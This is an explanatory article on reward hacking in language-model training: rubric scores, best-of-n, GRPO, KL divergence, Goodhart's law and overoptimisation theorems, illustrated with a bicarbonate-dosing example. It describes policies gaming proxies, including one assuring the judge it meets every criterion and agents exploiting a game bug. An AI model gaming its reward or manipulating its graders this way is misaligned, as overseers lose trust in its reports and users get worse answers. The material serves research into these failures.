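# How reward models and scoring rubrics diverge from intended outcomes under repeated optimisation

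## What is a model being trained towards when a rubric scores it?

Reward hacking means raising a score while moving away from the purpose the score serves. It became a practical concern for language models because of the later stage of their training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, and developers then train it to give helpful, accurate and safe responses. No simple program can measure those qualities, so developers use a stand-in that gives each response a score, and they train the model to raise that score. People also use such scores without any training, to choose among several drafts or to revise one draft repeatedly. The score can keep rising after the responses have started to get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good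 one once it becomes a target.

No score fully measures the intended outcome, which is everything designers want from a response, so they optimise a proxy score instead. For a rubric-based score, someone writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for grading a response. A second language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into one number. An optimiser then changes the policy, which is the model under training seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible response, so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

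Each step in rubric-based training can fail. The rubric can be incomplete, either omitting something important or giving it too little weight. The judge can make an error in applying a criterion as written. The single score doesn't show which criteria a response met, so a sound response and a poor one can score the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compressing a many-sided objective into a score. The optimiser reinforces everything in a high-scoring response, including parts that no criterion covers.

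### Reward models and rubrics

The older stand-in is a reward model, which learns from preference comparisons to give each response a single score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, sets out the usual recipe. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The developers then took a language model, gave it a single number r as its output in place of text, and adjusted it to make the following quantity small on average:

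−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a person will prefer one response to the other. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not in their training data about 70% of the time.

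A reward model learns from preferred and rejected responses without stated criteria, so anything that distinguishes them in the data can affect its score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the things reward models tend to pick up. A rubric states the criteria beforehand, often with a separate list for each prompt. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a rubric should have an explicit structure, with criteria written in plain language and divided into independent units that different graders can check with the same result. A reward model can also use a rubric. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues train one to read a rubric before it picks the better of two responses.

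Rubrics spread from grading into training during 2025 and 2026, largely because many tasks lack an answer key. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, had brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where software can compare a final answer with the known one or run a set of tests. Wolfe observes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that relying on checkable answers makes this method reliable but also confines it to such fields. A question about treating a patient may have several acceptable answers, which differ in completeness and caution. Physicians had already written criteria for evaluating responses to the 5,000 clinical conversations in a benchmark called HealthBench, and Gunjal and colleagues used criteria of that kind as a training signal.

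### A medical question and its score

One prompt from their training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction can do harm. Five of the rubric's seven criteria are enough to show how it works. Answer A recommends 150 mEq, explains why the first correction should be partial and warns about going too fast, but shows no calculation. Answer B works carefully through the formula with all the patient's values and recommends the full 780 mEq, with no warning.

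| Criterion | Weight | True of A? | True of B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | no | yes |
| Fails to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | no | yes |

The last criterion is negative: it describes a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that handles both kinds, with minus signs dropped from the weights:

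reward = (weight of positive criteria satisfied + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight.

The total here is 18. Answer A earns 5 + 4 for what it contains and 1 for the fault it avoids, so its reward is 10/18, or 0.56. Answer B earns 5 + 3, which makes 8/18, or 0.44. (Gunjal and colleagues word faults as virtues in their own formula, as in "avoids misinformation", and the arithmetic comes out the same.)

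A correctly scores higher than B, but the margin is small given that B recommends five times the reference dose. The list gives 8 points for showing the working and 5 for the safe dose. If the judge wrongly credited B with explaining partial correction, that single error would raise B to 12/18 and put it ahead of A.

The judge can also read the whole rubric at once and return a single rating from 1 to 10, a method Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. Designers then don't have to tune weights by hand, but nobody can trace how the judge combined the criteria into a rating.

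### Three ways of raising the score

Suppose the policy produces two more answers to the same question. Answer C applies the formula to the patient's values and recommends 150 mEq without giving a reason or a warning, and it scores 13/18. Answer D scores 5/18 because it only explains that correction should be partial at first, since overcorrection is risky, and includes no calculation or dose.

The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Of these four responses, the user receives C. The optimisation comes entirely from this selection, since the model's parameters don't change.

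Reinforcement learning changes the parameters. Much rubric-based training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It goes through a cycle:

1. The current policy produces a group of responses to one prompt, here A to D.
2. The judge and the formula score each response: 10/18, 8/18, 13/18 and 5/18.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average, 9/18, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is each response's advantage: about +0.34 for A, −0.34 for B, +1.37 for C and −1.37 for D.
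4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change probabilities too far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference policy.
5. The updated policy produces fresh responses, and the cycle starts again.

The exact advantages depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by three instead of four would give C an advantage of +1.19. *OR Else* (2026) also mentions this sensitivity. The ratios between the advantages stay the same under either convention, so training pushes against D, which is vague but cautious, four times as hard as against B, which recommends the full 780 mEq. With the one wrong verdict imagined above, the group average would rise to 10/18, A's advantage would fall to zero, and the update would make B's answer more likely. GRPO in this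 form also gives every word of a response the same advantage, so if C cited a guideline that does not exist, training would reinforce the citation too.

Gunjal and colleagues ran this procedure on roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, with 16 responses to a group. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. They compared the results with policies whose judge gave a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method, which was implicit aggregation rather than the weighted sum, scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini also graded that test, so anything it overrates would raise both the training reward and the test score. The GPQA-Diamond gain is largely free of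 that problem and much smaller. Negative criteria seem to have contributed little, since policies in a separate comparison scored 37.2% on HealthBench questions both with and without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make.

Iterative refinement, the third way, needs no training and no large group of samples. The model writes a draft, the judge lists the criteria the draft misses, the model revises it, and the process repeats. If A were the first draft, the judge would list the missing formula and patient values. A second draft could add both and score 18/18. Further revisions that still meet all five criteria would get the same score, whether they improve the draft or make it worse. Chen and colleagues group this method with selection among parallel drafts, as ways to use rubrics when a model answers.

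### Measuring how hard one has optimised

Researchers usually express the amount of optimisation as a KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting policy. They compute it by drawing responses from the new policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

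*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with only two possible responses, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-2 returns the bad response only when both draws are bad, which happens a quarter of the time. The divergence is therefore 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 nats. However large n becomes, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is its value when the policy always gives the good response.

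Many papers, including Gao and colleagues', computed the divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when each response is so improbable that the same one rarely turns up twice, as is generally the case for long free-text answers. By this formula, best-of-4 moves the policy at most 0.64 nats, best-of-1,000 at most about 5.9, and best-of-60,000 at most about 10.

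Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling set by the number of samples, and designers commonly limit the KL divergence by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) frames the problem as raising the proxy score as far as possible while keeping the divergence within K nats. Gao and colleagues plotted quality against divergence and found that quality first rises and then falls. They also warned against using divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect in their experiments, and a policy can drift in directions that change neither the proxy score nor the true quality. Divergence is hard to compute for iterative refinement, where the final draft depends on a whole exchange of drafts and feedback, but the number of rounds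 can serve as a cruder measure.

### Whether a proxy can be safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, so that moving from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. By this definition, the bicarbonate rubric is hackable if a clinician would prefer D's vagueness to B's dose.

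Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the robot can act at random, the same proxy becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing scores higher on the proxy than one that always cleans the kitchen (0.6 against 0), but is worth less to the owner (0.6 against 1).

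In general, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If a policy can vary slightly in every direction, and two such sums differ in more than scale, some small change will raise one and lower the other. Useful exceptions exist for any finite list of policies. But a language model picks its words at random from probabilities that training shifts by small amounts, so it is closer to the case of all policies.

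The theorem shows that damage is possible, but not how likely it is. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that no training run would visit, and their proofs cover only finite environments. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead proposes that reward hacking has occurred when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. Under this definition, a training run that gained a great deal of true reward and then lost half of that gain would not count as reward hacking, though its designers would have done better to stop earlier. Training past the peak in true reward is overoptimisation, and many researchers count it as reward hacking too.

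## What happens when a rubric leaves out something that matters?

An incomplete rubric can make training produce worse responses even when the judge applies every criterion correctly, because a quality that no criterion covers doesn't affect the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives two examples from medical answers: burying the decision under unrequested material, and adding a needless high-risk test. No criterion in the rubric forbids either, so neither lowers the score.

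Omitting a quality from the rubric doesn't by itself explain why that quality would get worse, since training could leave it unchanged. The usual explanation is that a response has limited room, so improving the listed qualities may leave less room for the others.

### Several qualities and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this competition. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Raising any attribute increases true utility, which represents the intended outcome. It also increases the state's cost, which has a fixed limit, so the attributes can't all keep rising. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers give an optimiser a proxy that rises with each attribute it includes but omits at least one of the L attributes. The optimiser then changes the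 state little by little, within the cost limit, until the proxy reaches its maximum.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives the example of a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers optimise a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality. True utility rises at first but later falls below its starting level, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes. If no attribute can fall below zero, true utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are each about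 7.07 and the other two are zero, which gives a true utility of only about 14.1.

By Theorem 1 in the paper, if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. Suppose one were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Putting those resources into a listed attribute would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been the highest-scoring one. The argument doesn't depend on how the optimiser works or on how much people value the omitted attribute.

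### Completeness against precision

As a smaller example, suppose a medical answer has a completeness c, which is how much of the necessary content it covers, and a precision p, which is how much of what it says is correct and necessary. Each is at least 1, and their sum is at most 10. The answer's true value is ln c + ln p. The logarithms give diminishing returns, so going from 1 to 2 adds as much value as going from 4 to 8. The rubric scores only completeness, and the judge measures it perfectly.

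| Completeness (proxy score) | Precision | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |

The first draft uses only 8 of the 10 available units, so completeness can rise to 6 without lowering precision. After that, each unit added to completeness has to come from precision. At (8, 2) the answer is worth exactly as much as the first draft, and at (9, 1) precision is at its minimum and the answer is clearly worse than the draft. The proxy score rises at every step. The best answer, (5, 5), is worth 3.22 and isn't on this path.

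An omission alone can therefore make quality rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues plotted a similar curve for reward models, but its shape by itself doesn't show that a scorer made mistakes.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, measured both qualities in real training. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, with the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. They defined precision as the share of a response's units, roughly its sentences, that are both necessary and factually correct. Graded by GPT-5.4, a stronger model, coverage of the rubric rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, while precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5% and responses became almost four times as long. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without a rubric, the trained model beat the original only 3.1% of the time. The effects were milder on scientific prompts, where precision fell from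 41.8% to 33.5% and the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons.

These results match the example in direction but not in every detail. In the medical run, coverage soon levelled off, yet precision and the win rate kept falling. Under a fixed budget, precision should fall only while completeness is rising, so some of the added text seems to have lowered precision without increasing coverage. Judge errors may also have contributed. But even in a run with a strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues saw completeness improve while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined, which is hard to explain by judge error alone.

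### When the loss is certain and when there is none

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which true utility must fall, which Theorem 1 does not establish. The condition is that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states within the cost limit and worth at least u is compact, ignoring the floors. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any one direction must eventually either exceed the limit or bring true utility below u. If the condition holds, then for any u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy ends with true utility at u or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

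The proof extends the earlier argument by starting from a state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. Moving a little from an omitted attribute to a listed one then raises the proxy further, provided the floor allows it. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. An optimiser that continues towards the highest attainable score will therefore end up among states worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can rise as far as possible while true utility keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

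Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the condition to hold. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility gained from a small increase, divided by the increase in cost. The set is compact if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, every attribute costs at least some minimum amount to raise, and each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. People then give up more and more of something scarce for something they already have in abundance.

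The result depends just as much on the floor, the lowest value precision can take. If that floor were 3 in the medical example, training would end at (7, 3), worth 3.04, and the final answer would be better than the first draft. There is a loss only if the floor is below 2, and the loss has no limit if precision can approach zero.

Other omissions do no harm because there is no trade-off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, and the proxy scores the listed ones the same way true utility does, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The steps from (4, 4) to (6, 4) are an example. In other cases there is a trade-off, but true utility is highest when it is made in full. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, x and y, whose sum can be at most 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the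 proxy is y alone. Moving one unit from x to y takes 1 from true utility and adds 2, so the proxy and true utility reach their maximums at the same point.

An omitted quality may also improve along with the listed ones. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to play the Atari game Riverraid with a proxy reward for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger models survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points even though the proxy didn't count points. Similarly, a rubric that rewards worked calculations could make the final dose more accurate even if it doesn't mention accuracy. But agents can also raise the proxy reward without improving the omitted quality. Some of the Riverraid agents earned a high proxy reward by finding a bug that held the plane still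 at the start while the game ran on. Across their other simulations, Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking occurred even when the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation.

### Proxies that mention everything

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks Theorem 2 is the wrong account of when proxies fail. Theorem 2 describes what would happen if floors were low, and they may not be. Its conditions also exclude any true utility with a lower limit, such as a quality rating from 1 to 10, even though optimising a bad proxy can obviously do harm on such a scale. If u is set below the lower limit, every state within the cost limit qualifies, and without floors that set is unbounded.

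Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimisation leaves the outcome worse than it was at the start. The medical example satisfies the condition when the floor for precision is 1, because no answer with a precision of 1 is worth more than 2.20, but not when the floor is 3. Actual Balance is also a more practical test for a rubric, because designers can ask whether an answer with none of the omitted quality, however good otherwise, would be worse than what the model already writes. That is surely true of factual accuracy but probably not of a friendly tone.

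Neth also objects that many real proxies include every attribute but combine them too simply, for instance by adding x and y when one matters far more than the other. Neither theorem covers this case, which describes a careful rubric with guessed weights rather well.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute that people care about but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. Its theorem assumes that the set of feasible states is bounded and uses the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. For a given level of true value η, some tradeoff proxy is guaranteed to bring the expected true value down to η or below as optimisation grows without limit if and only if the frontier contains a state whose true value is η or less.

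One half of the proof shows that a proxy that rises with every attribute must be highest somewhere on the frontier, since any other point could still be improved. For the other half, the paper takes any point on the frontier and constructs an increasing function that is highest only there. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent buys ingredients and prepares meals, with accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that reward both are still highest where the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

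In the medical example, a rubric can reward precision and still favour the same answer as a rubric that omits it. If the score is 2c + p, completeness counts double. On the frontier p equals 10 − c, so the score equals 10 + c and is highest at (9, 1), the same point as without precision. Lowering the weight on completeness from 2 to 1.01 wouldn't change this. But a score of 2 ln c + ln p, which keeps the original weights and adds diminishing returns, is highest near (6.7, 3.3), an answer worth 3.10. The form of the score can matter more than the weights. Ordinary rubrics add up points, as 2c + p does, but they award points for each criterion only once, which puts some limit on the gain from completeness.

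The theorem establishes only that a harmful proxy exists. Cross and colleagues note that estimating how likely one is would require a probability distribution over proxies, which their model doesn't include. A proof by Gupta and colleagues (2025), reported by Chen and colleagues, has the same limitation. It shows that for any finite, fixed list of criteria, some true reward has no correlation with the rubric's score, but that reward may not reflect what anyone wants. Mentioning every attribute also gives some protection, because a tradeoff proxy at least leads to the frontier rather than to a point like (1, 1), an answer that is both incomplete and imprecise.

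### How much optimisation the harm requires

These results describe a limit that no training run reaches. Cross and colleagues represent optimising power by a number k. At k = 0 the starting probabilities are unchanged, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with close to the highest proxy score. One such optimiser multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × proxy score) and rescales the results to add up to one. A policy trained to the optimum of its reward minus a KL penalty has the same form, with k equal to one divided by the penalty's weight.

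Suppose the starting policy writes a (4, 4) answer 90% of the time, a (6, 4) answer 9.99% of the time and a (9, 1) answer once in 10,000 times. The rubric scores each answer as 2c + p, which gives 12, 16 and 19. The average true value rises from 2.81 at k = 0 to 3.10 at k = 1, because most of the probability moves to (6, 4). It then drops to 2.90 at k = 2 and to 2.30 at k = 3, when the (9, 1) answer appears 89% of the time. The faulty rubric is therefore useful under mild optimisation but becomes harmful as optimisation gets stronger, well before the limit.

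*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general result of this kind, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information designers convey about the true reward, some proxy improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough and some of the policies it might otherwise choose are better than others. The paper also proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail.

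Predictions of the worst outcome rest on the strong assumption that optimisation is unlimited, but ordinary training can leave a policy worse than it started. In Ryu and colleagues' experiment, three passes through 12,519 medical prompts cut precision by almost half. A proxy that works well with a weaker optimiser may still fail with a stronger one. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, a road joins a highway and the proxy rewards the average speed of the cars. Small models let the cars they controlled merge, but larger ones stopped those cars on the ramp so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time, which the designers wanted to reduce.

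### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and narrow scope

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood glucose control, and in the video game Riverraid. They sorted the faults into three kinds, all of which have counterparts in rubrics.

| Fault | Example from traffic | Counterpart in a rubric | Proxies that lowered true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Penalising acceleration too little, and so carbon emissions | Giving 8 points for showing the working and 5 for a safe dose | 1 of 4 |
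| Wrong concept | Measuring average speed instead of commute time | Checking that an answer cites a guideline instead of whether it is accurate | 3 of 4 |
| Too narrow a scope | Monitoring highways but not local streets | Grading the first reply in a conversation but not the later ones | 1 of 1 |

Nine proxies are too few to establish which fault is worst, particularly as the researchers designed them. The counts also depend on how one increases optimisation. A Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as models grew, but longer training on it first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then eventually lowered the true reward. The categories also overlap. Omitting a quality is the same as giving it a weight of zero, yet Pan and colleagues classed a proxy that ignored the political cost of epidemic restrictions as a case of the wrong concept.

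The distinction is still useful because each fault needs a different repair, and adding a missing criterion may only turn an omission into a wrong weight. Ryu and colleagues added two criteria to every medical rubric, one requiring every part of the response to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. With them, precision after training was 27.6% rather than 25.5%, and the win rate was 4.3% rather than 3.1%. The two criteria were scored alongside a long list of things the answer must contain, which carry most of the weight in such rubrics. Their all-or-nothing form may also have been a problem. An answer with one unnecessary sentence fails the first criterion just as an answer with thirty does, so cutting 29 of the thirty doesn't improve the score on that criterion.

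Even well-chosen weights can become wrong during training. In the medical example, a little more precision is worth as much as a little more completeness at (4, 4), but four times as much at (8, 2). Chen and colleagues cite evidence of a similar problem in practice, where the weights people assign to criteria become less closely matched to how informative those criteria are as training goes on.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy repeatedly. They prove that a proxy built from the attributes with the highest sensitivity will improve true utility over a small enough change, as long as the optimiser reduces omitted attributes only when doing so increases listed ones. Designers can then choose the attributes again and continue. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and true utility, and that anyone who could do so would have little need for a proxy.

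## Why does true quality first rise and then fall as a proxy score keeps rising?

A rubric that omits something can make responses worse even if the judge never makes a mistake. Real scorers also make mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring response favours responses they overrate. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The more responses best-of-n draws, the more likely it is that the chosen one won because the scorer overrated it.

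The winner's curse explains why a high-scoring response disappoints, but not why it would be worse than a response with a lower score. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an error, both follow a normal distribution, and the error has nothing to do with the quality. Gao and colleagues show that responses with a given score then have an average quality of

overall average quality + (score − average score) × V / (V + E),

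where V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, responses that score 4 points above average are only 2 points better than average. Half of every gain is an illusion, but the other half is real, so quality keeps rising with the score. An error that is the same for every response does no harm at all. In the example given by *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the proxy adds a constant to the true reward. It still ranks responses correctly, so best-of-n picks the same response as it would with a perfect scorer.

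Best-of-n lowers quality only if the responses with the highest scores are worse, on average, than some with lower scores. Suppose a scorer ranks 99% of a policy's responses correctly, from 0 for the worst to 0.99 for the best, and each one's quality equals its rank. The other 1% are worthless, but the scorer ranks them above all the rest. Rank and quality still have a correlation of 0.94, so this scorer would look excellent in a routine check. Average quality is 0.49 for a single draw, 0.76 for best-of-4 and 0.81 for best-of-10. But with best-of-100, a worthless response is selected 63% of the time, and average quality drops to 0.36, lower than for a single draw. The selected response's average rank rises throughout, from 0.50 to 0.99.

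How true quality changes as the proxy score rises depends on the pattern of error in the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues list four possibilities: quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal.

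| Form | What breaks the link | Example with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the measure also selects for its noise | The judge credits a warning that isn't there, and that answer wins by luck |
| Extremal | The usual relationship doesn't hold at extreme scores | More worked steps go with better answers, until there are so many that they bury the dose |
| Causal | The policy changes the measure without affecting the goal | Well-informed answers often cite guidelines, so the policy adds citations without being better informed |
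| Adversarial | An agent with different goals manipulates the measure | The policy adds a line assuring the judge that the answer meets every criterion |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the first two forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Choosing basketball players by height alone is a regressional failure because tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best. An extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change outside the familiar range. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. A simple rule may fit the cases people have observed and fail beyond them, or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the gauge reads too low. Gao and colleagues suggest how the first cause could affect a reward model. If longer answers are always better in its training data,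 it may learn that length is good without limit. They had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

*Embedded Agency* also suggests that regressional error should be the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' theorem shows how far to discount a noisy score. In the normal example, that means halving each score's distance from the average. This corrects the forecast of the winner's quality but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same response still wins. Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that no inexact measure can avoid the effect.

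The adversarial form needs a second party. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to behave this way, and warned that their results might not apply to models that could.

### How Gao and colleagues measured the curve

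Measuring true quality throughout optimisation would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reference reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the reference model.

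They let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in the reference score. Two formulas fitted the results well:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In the first formula, α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β determines how quickly that rate falls as d grows. R is highest at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats. By the usual formula for best-of-n, reaching that divergence takes about 148 responses.

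| d | Divergence (nats) | n (approximate) | Gain in reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The curve is very flat near its peak when plotted against the number of samples. Stopping at 25 samples instead of 148 would lose only 6% of the possible gain, and so would continuing to 1,400. With these constants, quality would fall back to its starting level only after about 24 million samples.

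The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), then declines more gently because a logarithm grows slowly. The formula can't be right very near d = 0, where it gives an infinitely steep rise. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the reference score against the proxy score instead of divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

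The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimisation, but surprisingly, both peaked at almost the same divergence.

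Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two forms of Goodhart's law. Because the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, they interpret the gap between its slope and α as regressional error, which makes gains smaller but can't reverse them. They attribute most of β, and so the decline, to extremal error, which arises as the policy moves away from the kind of responses the proxy was trained on. This is a plausible reading of the fitted curves, but the experiment didn't separate the two kinds of error. It also measured only how far the proxies departed from the reference model, so it leaves out any overoptimisation caused by differences between people's recorded choices and what they really want.

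### The same curve without a reward model

Some training methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The policy then acts as its own reward model, and a response's implied score is a constant times log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy).

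Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO also overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings for how far the policy could move from the starting model. They measured win rate by how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence from the starting model increased, although the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. When the limits on divergence were loose, models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the training data.

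Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in quality without favouring Gao and colleagues' formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference data that constrain the policy too little. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. DPO's training loss is then at its minimum whenever the first two responses have equal implied scores. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them meets this condition, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to the third response, which appears in neither comparison. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible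 responses, and training can push probability towards the rest without raising the loss. The researchers saw all three methods do this in a small simulated task.

### How much gain the data can support

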